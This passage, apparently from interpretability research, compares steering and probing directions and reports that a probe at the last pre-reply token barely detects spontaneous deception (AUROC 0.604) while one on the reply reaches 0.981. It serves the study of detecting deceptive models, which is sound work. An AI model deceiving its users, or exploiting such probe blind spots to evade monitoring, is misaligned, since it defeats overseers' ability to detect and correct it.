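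The direction that detects a trait best may also differ from the one that steers best. Luikham's most effective steering directions came from the last token before the reply, but a probe at that token could barely detect spontaneous deception (an AUROC of 0.604), while a probe on the reply reached 0.981. Running the reversed test on one direction and steering with the other leaves both only partly tested, so each direction needs both tests, along with its own cosines with the good-versus-bad axes.
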